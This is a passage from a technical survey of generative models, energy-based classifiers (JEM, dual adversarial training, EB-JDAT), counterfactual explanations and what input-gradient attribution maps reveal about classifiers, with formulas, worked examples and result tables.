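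To match units with objects, they enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image and marked the area where the unit's activity exceeded a threshold. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs to outline hundreds of kinds of object, marked each object's area. The score for a unit and an object is the area where their two regions overlap divided by the total area the regions cover together, measured over many generated images. Two regions of equal size that overlap by half score 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint.

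In a generator of living-room pictures with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, and the units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. When Bau and colleagues asked people to name the 512 units in one layer, the people agreed on a name for 201. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those 201, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. The method can only use names that the outlining network has learned, so it had no name for a unit that consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture.

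A unit may be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw it. To find the units that do help, Bau and colleagues searched for the 20 that together had the largest effect on each kind of object, then set their activity to zero. In conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that, for the generator, some objects are optional while others help define the scene. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the generator uses more than 20 units to draw tables.

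Radford and colleagues had done a rougher version of this experiment in 2015. They removed 200 feature maps associated with windows from a bedroom generator, which then mostly drew other objects in place of windows.

Switching on the same 20 door units at different places in pictures of churches produced doors whose size, material and style suited the building. Switching them on in the sky or on a tree produced nothing. The later layers must therefore be able to suppress the units' signal, so the label "door" describes their effect only in some surroundings.

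Bau and colleagues also found 20 units that caused visible flaws and switched them off. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real images. The test used images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain for an average image would be smaller.

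Unlike a probe of the discriminator, these interventions provide causal evidence. The generator doesn't choose between labels, so the interventions reveal its model of images. Researchers have since looked for similar structure in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

### When likelihood and distinguishability agree

Most generative models don't need a discriminator. Their training maximizes likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data. Under some conditions, this goal coincides with producing samples that a classifier can't distinguish from real data.

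Goodfellow demonstrated one such case. Take a model with a computable density p_m, and build a discriminator from it by the formula D = p_m/(p_m + p_g), where p_g is the source of fake samples. Before every training step, make p_g a frozen copy of p_m. The gradient of the discriminator's objective with respect to the model's parameters θ is then

½ E_data[ ∇θ log p_m(x) ]

which is half the likelihood gradient. The terms from the fake samples cancel because the model's probabilities always sum to 1. Learning to distinguish real data from one's own current samples is therefore, at each step, the same as maximizing likelihood.

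The result doesn't extend to an ordinary GAN, where the generator learns from a separate discriminator. Goodfellow shows that to follow the likelihood gradient, the generator would have to minimize −D/(1 − D), while in the original GAN it minimizes log(1 − D). For a sample with D = 0.75, the two losses are −3 and −1.4, but for one with D = 0.99 they are −99 and −4.6. Training a GAN this way would depend almost entirely on the rare samples that look very real, which makes the gradient too noisy to use.

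Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, extend the argument to models of text. They start with log-linear models, in which the log-probability of a text is a weighted sum of features fᵢ with weights θᵢ, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The last layer of most language models has this form. For such a model q,

∂/∂θᵢ E_data[ log q(x) ] = E_data[ fᵢ(x) ] − E_q[ fᵢ(x) ]

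The right-hand side is a feature's average value in real text minus its average value in the model's text, and a discriminator that relies on that feature uses this same difference. If "the" is more frequent in real text, the discriminator can use it to spot fakes, and likelihood training raises the word's weight in the model. When the likelihood reaches its maximum, none of the features distinguishes the model's text from real text.

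The agreement depends on the model and the discriminator having similar capacity. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling people's ages as equally likely from 0 up to some maximum. Maximizing likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower limit would give that person's age a probability of zero. But that model puts about a sixth of people at 100 or older, which a discriminator would easily detect. A lower maximum would make the model harder to distinguish from the real population but worsen its likelihood. The two criteria conflict because the model is too simple to correct the errors the discriminator detects.

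If the model can grow, it can incorporate the discriminator. Suppose a discriminator f outputs values between 0 and 1, and its average is higher by a on the model's samples than on the training data. Multiplying the model's probabilities by exp(−a·f(x)) and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the average loss on the training data by at least a²/2, or 0.02 per example when a = 0.2. Rescaling over all possible texts is impossible in practice, but a discriminator that scores one word at a time requires only a sum over the vocabulary. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues think this helps explain why GANs never caught on for text but had more to offer for large images, whose likelihood is harder to compute.

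### A likelihood model as its own discriminator

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, turned this connection into a way to improve finished image generators. They take a trained model with density p_θ, keep a frozen copy p_ref, and define a discriminator without adding a network:

D(x) = σ( log [ p_θ(x) / p_ref(x) ] )

where σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. The frozen copy supplies the fake images. Training adjusts θ so that D is high on real images and low on the fakes. With unlimited capacity, the best D has the logit log(p_data/p_ref), so p_θ must equal p_data. For a diffusion model, whose density is expensive to compute, Zheng and colleagues compare how well the two copies predict the noise added to an image. If the trainable copy does better, the image counts as more likely to be real.

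Both copies start out identical, so D is 1/2 everywhere, and Goodfellow's calculation shows that the first update is an ordinary likelihood step in the exact version of the objective. As the copies diverge, the updates start to differ from those of likelihood training. Likelihood training penalizes a model heavily for giving any training image a very low probability, so a model of limited capacity spreads its density too widely and some samples come out blurry. The new objective also lowers the probability of the model's own unrealistic samples.

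Zheng and colleagues repeat the procedure in rounds, using the best model from each round as the frozen copy in the next. Each round takes less than 1% as much training as the original run. After many rounds, the FID of a leading diffusion model fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, and another's fell from 1.96 to 1.26 on large ImageNet pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, continuing the original training brought no improvement. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same objective to diffusion models that write text in a few steps.

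Researchers can split this discriminator's logit into two known parts, the log-density under each copy, which they can't do with BigGAN's. The logit's input gradient is the difference between the two copies' scores. But better pictures don't imply a more accurate density. The log-densities of images are so large that Zheng and colleagues have to multiply the logit by a small factor β. This makes the optimum proportional to p_data^(1/β) · p_ref^(1 − 1/β), which exaggerates the differences between the data and the frozen copy. Suppose β is 0.5, and one image has density 0.6 in the data and 0.2 under the frozen copy, while another has 0.2 and 0.6. The first image is three times as common as the second in the data, but the optimal model would make it 27 times as common. Zheng and colleagues use even smaller values of β and stop each round at the model that performs best, well before any such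 optimum, so the final p_θ is not a reliable estimate of how common an image is.

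## Classifiers trained as energy-based models

Salimans and colleagues made the shared level of a classifier's logits meaningful by training the classifier against a generator. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) did this with the classifier alone, by treating its logits as a model of images and labels together, called a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The network keeps the usual form of a classifier, but its logits determine both the label and how probable the image is.

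### A density in the logits

An energy-based model makes the probability of an input proportional to exp(−energy). In JEM, the energy of an image x paired with a label y is minus the logit of that label, which gives

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(f_y(x)) over every label and every possible image. It is one fixed number for the whole network, and nobody can compute it. Adding up the joint probabilities over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

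p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels Z and leaves the ordinary softmax for p(y|x), so this reading of the logits doesn't change the classifier's predictions. The energy of the image is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is the logarithm of the sum in the second formula.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 8.76. The class probabilities are therefore 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the log-sum-exp is log 8.76, or 2.17. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp to 7.17, which multiplies the unnormalised density by e⁵, or about 148. Two images with these two sets of logits would get the same label with the same confidence, even though the model assigns one about 148 times the density of the other.

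Grathwohl and colleagues write that they have found "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". The formula applies to any classifier, but the usual loss, cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), doesn't change when the same amount is added to all of an input's logits. An ordinary classifier's implicit density is therefore largely a by-product of training, which matters to anyone interpreting the gradients of its logits. JEM adds a second training objective that fits the density to the data.

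### Training with Langevin samples

JEM's training raises log p(x,y), which is log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary classifier training. The second has the gradient

∇θ log p(x) = ∇θ LSE(x) − E[ ∇θ LSE(x′) ]

where LSE is the log-sum-exp, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the average runs over images x′ drawn from the model's own distribution. Training raises the log-sum-exp on real photographs and lowers it on the model's samples. Without the second part, the network could increase the log-sum-exp everywhere at once and learn nothing about the data.

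The samples come from Langevin dynamics, and each step has the form

x ← x + ∇ₓ LSE(x) + 0.01·ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1, drawn separately for each pixel, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled photographs and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Take a batch of images from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing about 5% of them with pure noise.
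3. Apply 20 Langevin steps to these images.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the cross-entropy, raise the log-sum-exp on the photographs and lower it on the samples. Return the samples to the store.

The store saves time because a sample can develop over many rounds. When Grathwohl and colleagues started every sample afresh, they needed at least 80 steps per round for stable training, and each step takes about as much computation as a training step for an ordinary classifier.

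Langevin dynamics samples correctly only if the noise matches the step size. For steps this large, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would destroy the image. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01 and acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. With so little noise, the procedure is close to plain gradient ascent, so training lowers the density wherever the ascent ends. The learned density is therefore a rough approximation to the one that maximum likelihood would give.

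The label term needs no samples, so this bias doesn't affect it directly. Grathwohl and colleagues tried splitting the objective into log p(x|y) + log p(y) instead, which makes learning the labels depend on the sampler too, and accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell to 30.1%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varies the relative weights of the two terms in the standard split while keeping the architecture and data fixed.

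### What JEM learned

On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier. Most of this gap comes from removing batch normalisation, not from the energy term. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM without this component, which rescales activations using the statistics of a whole batch, and an ordinary classifier without it reaches only 93.6%.

JEM's images had an FID of 38.4, while two dedicated generators scored about 25 (lower is better). JEM's published scores cover only the tenth of its samples that the classifier was most confident about. This selection raised its Inception Score, another measure of image quality, from 7.79 to 8.76 (higher is better).

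Energy training improved calibration on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Without it, the same architecture was 74.2% accurate and badly overconfident. JEM was 72.2% accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly.

A density should also help to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. JEM's density scored 0.67 on house numbers. Glow, a generative model with an exactly computable density, scored 0.05 because it nearly always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs. But the ordinary classifier scored 0.93 using only the probability of its top class, and it also beat JEM's density on two of the three other sets of unfamiliar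 images.

The size of JEM's score, the gradient of its log-density, detected out-of-distribution images better than the density itself, with an AUROC of 0.83 on house numbers. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that this is because an image can have a high density yet lie on a peak so narrow that samples almost never land there, and the density changes quickly around such a peak.

*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The best run matched the original accuracy, at 92.88%, with a somewhat worse FID of 44.46. The detection result was much less stable. Knopov trained the model twice from different random starts, and the final usable versions had AUROCs of 0.568 and 0.608 on house numbers. Earlier in training, both runs spent long periods below 0.5, meaning the models tended to assign higher probability to house numbers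 than to familiar photographs. Between the 65th and 115th passes through the training data in one run, the AUROC swung between 0.418 and 0.568 while accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 92.9%. Networks with almost equal accuracy can therefore have quite different densities, so a researcher who wants to interpret a JEM's density has to test it separately.

Of all the images that Grathwohl and colleagues generated, the 100 to which the JEM assigned the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the density was highest for centred objects on white backgrounds. They also noticed that samples newly started from noise nearly always looked like frogs, while the oldest samples in the store looked like cars. They attribute this to the store, which mixes samples that have run for different numbers of steps. Some of what a JEM represents about images may therefore come from its training procedure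 rather than the photographs.

Energy training also changes the label predictions, because both terms adjust the same parameters. In one test, Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels until the network gave "car" a probability above 90%. The result was still unstructured noise with the ordinary classifier, but parts of a car appeared with JEM. The search maximized only p(y|x), so the difference can't come from including the density in the search. Separating the label term from the density term after training does not recover the classifier that label training alone would have produced.

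### Why training collapses

The models in the original work regularly diverged during training, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them, often from a saved version with a new random seed. They traced the problem to occasional samples from the store with unusually high energy. Such a sample produces a gradient many times larger than the others do, which disrupts the parameters. Clipping large gradients and discarding unusual samples either failed to solve the problem or made the model worse.

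All four of Knopov's runs, two of them with a modified sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs for which the collapse was recorded, test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within one epoch. The log-sum-exp on the samples dropped from about 0.3 to below −37, but on real photographs it moved by only about 1. This is consistent with a bad sample setting off the collapse, although Knopov had not kept the records needed to identify one.

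According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions of JEM either kept the sampling loop and made it more stable and less compute-intensive, or replaced it with a trained generator. Nearly all of this work used images, so little is known about how JEMs handle tabular data.

### Dual Adversarial Training

*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps JEM's interpretation of the logits but changes how both terms are trained. "Adversarial" here refers to attacks on images. Unlike a GAN, the method has no generator network.

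Yin and colleagues use robust training for the label term. For the energy term, they train the network to distinguish real photographs from contrastive images, which replace JEM's samples. As in the classifier of Salimans and colleagues, the probability D that an image is real is S/(S + 1), where S is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Yin and colleagues make the contrastive images from unrelated photographs instead of using a generator. They pick a class at random and change the photograph through repeated gradient steps that raise that class's logit, with no added noise and no limit on the total change. Training then lowers D on the resulting images.

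The training signal from this objective weakens once the network has separated real photographs from contrastive images, because each photograph is weighted by 1 − D and each contrastive image by D. A contrastive image with a log-sum-exp of −37, as in Knopov's collapses, would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶. JEM's objective gives every sample full weight, however extreme its energy. Robust training on the labels also helps keep training stable, because it limits how steeply the logits can change with the pixels. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary label training instead, the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels grew by orders of magnitude. The full method never diverged in five runs on each of three datasets.

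Training has two stages. The first is robust training alone, which can be skipped by starting from an existing robust classifier. The second adds the energy term and takes roughly one pass through the data or less on ImageNet. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels. The attacks can change an image by at most 3.0, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes.

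| Network and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, robust training only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50, dual, up to 15 steps | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50, dual, up to 30 steps | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, robust training only | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, dual, up to 110 steps | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

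Using more steps to make contrastive images during training improved the generated images but reduced classification accuracy, far more in the smaller network than in the larger one.

The ConvNeXt-Large comparison makes the energy term look better than it is. The robust-only network was trained against a different attack, which limits the change to each pixel separately, and it kept 59.40% accuracy against that attack. A dual version trained against the same attack kept 57.94%. The energy term therefore slightly reduced robustness, and the large gain in the table comes from training against the attack used in the test. The robust-only FID of 44.46 is the score of the unmodified starting photographs, because Yin and colleagues chose the number of generation steps that gave each network its best score, and for this network that number was zero.

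An FID of 3.29 is still very good for a classifier. It matches one dedicated generator (3.30) and beats a well-known diffusion model (3.60), though the best generator in the comparison reached 1.73. Some of this quality comes from the starting photographs, and traces of their backgrounds remain in the finished images. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), the conference version of the work, training and generating from pure noise worsened the FID on CIFAR-10 from 7.57 to 13.72.

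JEM's good calibration did not reliably carry over. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for robust training alone. But for one large ImageNet network, the gap grew from 2.7% to 20% with up to 30 steps and to 35% with up to 65 steps.

### Where the data lie, but not how common they are

Yin and colleagues also worked out what a network would learn from their energy term if it had unlimited capacity and data and the gradient steps always found the image with the lowest energy. If D were higher in one region than elsewhere, the steps would move the contrastive images there, and training would lower D in that region until it was no higher than elsewhere. Training settles when D is 1/2 on every image that could come from the data and at most 1/2 everywhere else.

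If D is 1/2, the exponentials of the logits add up to 1, so the log-sum-exp and the energy are both zero. The logits then equal log p(y|x). An image with class probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 would have logits of −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, whether it was an ordinary photograph or a very unusual one. In JEM, the shared level of the logits is supposed to represent the density. In this model, it can only separate the region where data lie from the rest of the space. Yin and colleagues say that the model "cannot distinguish between common and rare examples" within the region of the data, and cannot be used to estimate density.

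In practice, the search takes a limited number of steps and does not find the lowest energy. Yin and colleagues argue that the network may therefore capture some variation in density, and cite the varied, realistic images it generates as evidence. But the search for each image starts from a different photograph, which could supply the variety even if the energy were flat across the data.

The energy was not especially good at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution either. For the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the probability of the top class.

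### Bringing attacked images into the density

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, combined robustness and generation in a different way. They compared the energies of three kinds of image: real photographs, attacked photographs and the model's own samples. An attack changed a photograph's energy by an average of 10.18 in an ordinary classifier, 5.93 in JEM and 1.46 after robust training. But the energies of generated images were much closer to those of real photographs in JEM than in robust classifiers. They reasoned that a network that assigned similar energies to all three kinds might be accurate, robust and able to generate images.

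EB-JDAT adds a third term to JEM's objective. For each photograph, the method searches among permitted changes for the one that raises the energy most, then trains the network to bring the altered photograph's energy back towards the original's. The other two terms train the network to classify attacked images and, as in JEM, fit the density with Langevin samples.

The best version of EB-JDAT reached 90.39% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and an FID of 27.42. Its accuracy was 66.30% under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, while JEM's was only 4.28% in the same test. Yin and colleagues report 40.5% for JEM on CIFAR-10, but they limited the overall size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, so the robustness figures for EB-JDAT and Dual Adversarial Training are not comparable.

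Jiang and colleagues also removed terms one at a time from a slightly weaker version. With only the robust label term, the FID was 173.53. Adding the term for attacked images lowered it to 42.57, and then adding the Langevin samples lowered it only to 39.67. Almost all the improvement in image quality therefore came from flattening the energy around real photographs. Robust classifiers can often generate recognisable images without any energy term, which makes this result less surprising.

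Unlike Dual Adversarial Training, EB-JDAT tries to model the full density, but it depends on the same imperfect sampler as JEM. Jiang and colleagues describe training on complex images as an unsolved problem. Their ImageNet test used only 100 of the 1,000 classes, at 64×64 pixels, and the method's accuracy was 63.02% normally and 32.40% under attack.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would alter the model's output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it with monthly expenses 10% lower. For an image classifier, a program usually starts from the original image and follows gradients to minimize

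loss(x′, target label) + λ · distance(x′, x)

where x′ is the changed image and λ sets how strongly to penalize large changes. This is nearly the same calculation as an attack on the classifier, and with an ordinary classifier it often has the same result.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods for changing an image of a handwritten 9 so that a simple classifier would label it a 7. The first changed the image so little that it still looked like the same 9. The second produced something like an adversarial example. The third produced a convincing 7, but it used a separate generative model to do so. The classifier labelled all three images 7 with high confidence. The third image is the most appealing, but its realism may come entirely from the generative model, in which case the image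 reveals little about the classifier.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two standards. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real examples of the target class, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. To find out what the model has learned, they draw Langevin samples using the target class's logit, as if the classifier were a JEM. Their method lowers the counterfactual's energy during the search, so the result should look realistic only if the model has learned realistic structure.

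This idea of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which concerns how a model arrives at its output. In an ordinary classifier, Langevin samples depend partly on the shared level of the logits, which doesn't affect the label. A counterfactual could therefore match those samples closely without showing how the classifier distinguished a 9 from a 7.

A hybrid model can produce counterfactuals without a helper. Yin and colleagues changed training photographs towards other classes and used FID to measure how closely the results resembled real photographs of the target class, with lower scores meaning a closer match. They compared their hybrid, a network trained with Dual Adversarial Training, with an ordinary classifier and RATIO, a robust classifier that also learns to be unsure about unfamiliar images. When RATIO gave the target class an average probability of about 0.89, its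 counterfactuals had an FID of 43.18. The hybrid reached about the same confidence with half the permitted change and an FID of 25.53. The ordinary classifier's images were also worse than the hybrid's at similar confidence, since following its gradients mostly adds noise that people can't interpret.

In one ImageNet example, the network gave a photograph a 3% chance of showing a bullfrog and a 7% chance of showing an iguana. Changing the photograph towards the bullfrog class raised the bullfrog's probability to 92%, and changing it towards the iguana class raised the iguana's to 99%.

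Yin and colleagues describe these counterfactuals as faithful to the target class, but FID measures what Altmeyer and colleagues call plausibility. Whether the pictures explain the decision is a separate question. They come from raising the target's logit, which is the sum of two parts:

f_y(x) = log p(y|x) + LSE(x)

Like an input gradient, a counterfactual can therefore mix changes that affect the label with changes that only make the image more typical. A researcher can easily use the logits to measure how much each change affects the label and how much it affects typicality.

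*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) used counterfactuals to train the model. Its objective resembles JEM's, with counterfactuals in place of Langevin samples. Training raises the target logit on real examples of the target class and lowers it on counterfactuals for that class, until the counterfactuals are hard to tell apart from real examples. Unfinished counterfactuals, which have changed only slightly, serve as adversarial examples for robust training.

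Across nine datasets, four of them artificial, the distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class fell by 16% on average. It fell by 59% on one artificial dataset and by about 10% on three of the four real tables of financial, census or housing data. The fourth table showed no clear change. The method can also protect features that people cannot change, such as a loan applicant's age, by making the model rely on them less. With these features fixed, the changes needed to obtain the desired label were 18% smaller on average, but larger for credit-card data and handwritten digits. Altmeyer and colleagues think the digit comparison unfairly favored the ordinary classifier, because tiny adversarial changes could flip its labels.

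## What input gradients reveal about a classifier

Adding the same amount to all of a classifier's logits doesn't change its predictions. JEM uses this shared level to represent how typical an image is. Srinivas and Fleuret worked out how the freedom to change it affects maps of a single logit's input gradient, one of the most common ways to explain an image classifier.

### A shift that changes the map but not the decision

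Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, and two classes whose logits are 3a and a. The first logit exceeds the second by 2a, so the network picks the first class whenever a is positive, and b has no effect. The gradient of the first logit is (3, 0), which correctly gives b no importance.

Adding g = 10b to both logits makes them 3a + 10b and a + 10b. The first logit's lead is still 2a, so the probabilities are unchanged for every input. But the gradient of the first logit is now (3, 10), and a map of it would show b as more than three times as important as a. Adding −3a to the original logits instead would make the first logit zero everywhere, so its map would be blank.

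The same holds for any network and any function g(x). Adding g(x) to every logit adds ∇ₓg(x) to each logit's gradient but leaves the predictions unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They added up the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. All the output probabilities stayed the same. They explained the network's predictions with Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes a coarse heatmap from the gradient of a logit with respect to the activations of a late layer, instead of the pixels. The heatmap for "soccer ball" moved to the top-left corner of the photograph, and so did the heatmaps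 for other classes and photographs. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

Anyone with access to a collection of shared models could make this change, and users would struggle to notice it because the outputs are identical. Further training wouldn't remove it, since the loss doesn't depend on the added term.

### The logit gradient as a score

If logit gradients can take any form, it is puzzling that the maps of ordinary classifiers so often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's answer relies on reading the logits as a density, as JEM does. If all classes are equally common, p(x|y=i) is proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)), and so

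∇ₓ fᵢ(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|y=i)

The logit gradient is the score of the network's implicit density for that class. (Unequal classes would only add a constant to the log-density, which disappears from the gradient.) A small change to a bright pixel would therefore make the image much more or less typical of the class, according to the implicit density. In the example, the shift of 10b means that raising b by 1 multiplies the density by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in both classes. The map shows that density accurately but is misleading about the decision, because the shared factor cancels when the classes are compared.

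Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that input-gradient maps look sensible because an ordinary classifier's implicit density has come to resemble the real distribution of images in each class, even though the training objective doesn't require it to.

Feature visualisation can be read the same way. It changes an image step by step to raise a logit, which moves the image towards a mode of the implicit density, where the density for that class peaks. Many versions of the method also favour natural-looking images or jitter the image between steps, and Srinivas and Fleuret regard these as biased ways of sampling from the density. For the shifted logit 3a + 10b, each step changes b more than three times as much as a, so b, the irrelevant input, would dominate the final image.

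Pixel deletion is a test for maps. A researcher replaces the pixels that a map ranks as least relevant with a neutral value and measures how much the network's output changes. If the map is good, the output should hardly change. When the output is a logit, the change is

fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) = log [ p(x′|y=i) / p(x|y=i) ]

where x′ is the altered image. The test therefore measures whether the altered image is as typical of the class as the original was, which is a property of the implicit density. In the shifted example, changing b from 1 to 0 lowers both logits by 10, so b looks extremely relevant, and the misleading map (3, 10) passes the test. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in the probabilities or in accuracy instead.

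Some newer tests still use raw logits. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) evaluates attribution methods, which rate how much each part of the input matters, by comparing an image with similar ones made by a GAN. An image counts as similar if the network puts it in the same class and its logit for that class is close to the original's. With two classes, logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88%, while logits of 3 and 2.9 give it 52%. Two images with these outputs would count as similar because the first class has a logit of 3 in both, even though its probability is much higher for one image than for the other.

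### Improving and damaging the implicit density

To test their hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret needed to make the implicit density better or worse and see whether the maps followed. They used an 18-layer network and the CIFAR-100 photographs. To improve the density they added score matching to the usual training. Score matching fits a model's score to the score of the real data. It minimizes the average over the training images of

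trace(∇ₓ² fᵢ(x)) + ½‖∇ₓ fᵢ(x)‖²

where i is the correct class. The first term adds up the curvature of the logit along every pixel, and it is strongly negative when the logit falls away on all sides of the image. The second is half the squared length of the gradient, which is small when the image sits at a flat top. Together they favour a density with its peaks at real images.

Computing the curvature exactly takes too much computation for a large network. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding a little random noise to the image and measuring how far the logit rises or falls, which takes only one extra run of the network. They also had to penalize very large curvatures, because otherwise training can keep lowering the objective by creating an ever narrower spike in the logit at each training image.

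The opposite treatment, which they call anti-score-matching, rewarded high curvature up to a limit. They trained a fourth network with gradient-norm regularisation, which penalises only the squared length of the logit gradient.

They then generated images from each network by starting from random inputs and using gradient ascent to increase the intended class's logit. The GAN-test score is a separately trained classifier's accuracy at recognising the intended class in these images. It measures the quality of the images but not their variety.

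| Training | Accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |

No network produced realistic images, but the score-matching and gradient-norm networks produced smoother, less noisy ones. Judged by eye, the maps followed the same order, from clearest for these two networks to noisiest for the anti-score-matching one.

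The pixel-deletion results agree. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the least relevant pixels with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. When each network used its own maps, the score-matching and gradient-norm networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matching network the least. This is hard to interpret because a network that tolerates noise may also tolerate missing pixels, however good its maps are. They ran a second test on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace. Maps from the score-matching and gradient-norm networks did better than the ordinary network's own.

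The second result is more surprising, because a gradient from a different network can't describe how the ordinary network computes its answer, yet it was better at finding pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. The most likely reason is that these maps find the parts of a photograph that carry little information for any competent classifier. This supports the claim that the maps reflect the data. It also means that a good score on pixel deletion, even when measured by accuracy, doesn't show that a map is faithful to a particular network.

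### Is it the density or the smoothness?

Gradient-norm regularisation is hard to fit into this account. It uses only one of the two terms in the score-matching objective. Without the other, the curvature term, it isn't a density objective, because a flat density would minimise it. Yet its images are better than those from score matching, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why.

The size of that win depends on the settings. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of two score-matching settings. Two combinations beat the gradient-norm network's 80.07%, and the better one reached 85.64%, with an accuracy of 75.37%. But seven of the 20 scored below the ordinary network, and neighbouring combinations sometimes differed by more than 20 points. Score matching can improve the implicit density a lot, but not reliably.

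A larger problem is that the treatments change two things at once. Score matching and gradient-norm regularisation both make the logits change more gently with the pixels, while anti-score-matching makes them more sharply curved. The clearer maps could come from a better density or just from smoother logits. (Work on robust classifiers has produced a rival explanation, based on robustness to changes that take an image away from the data.)

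One measurement also counts against a strong form of the hypothesis. Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to the photographs, and the ordinary network gave the noisy images a higher implicit density than the real ones. The network's density is therefore not accurate in every respect, so such accuracy can't explain why ordinary maps look sensible.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, might act as a mild gradient penalty. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, provide some support for a related idea. They show that, under certain assumptions about training close to convergence, a larger learning rate leads to a network whose log-probabilities curve less sharply with the input. Attacks on the image then change the network's attribution maps less. This could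 explain why ordinary training produces fairly smooth gradients, but gradients can be smooth without matching the distribution of real images.

### How free the shared level is in practice

The shift argument shows that a network could have misleading logit gradients, but not that ordinary networks do. Some results suggest that training partly constrains the logits' shared level, which the argument treats as free.

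The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final activations, so each activation has one weight per class. Adding the same amount to all of one activation's weights shifts every logit equally and leaves the loss unchanged. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that the gradients of the loss for these weights must therefore add up to zero. In the limit of very small training steps, the sum of the weights stays at its starting value. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, shrinks this sum towards zero. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that stochastic gradient descent with steps of realistic size approximately preserves such sums, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size.

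Neither paper discusses input gradients, but there is a consequence for them. If the sums of the last layer's weights and constants all reach zero, the logits of any image average to zero, and the predictions fix them completely:

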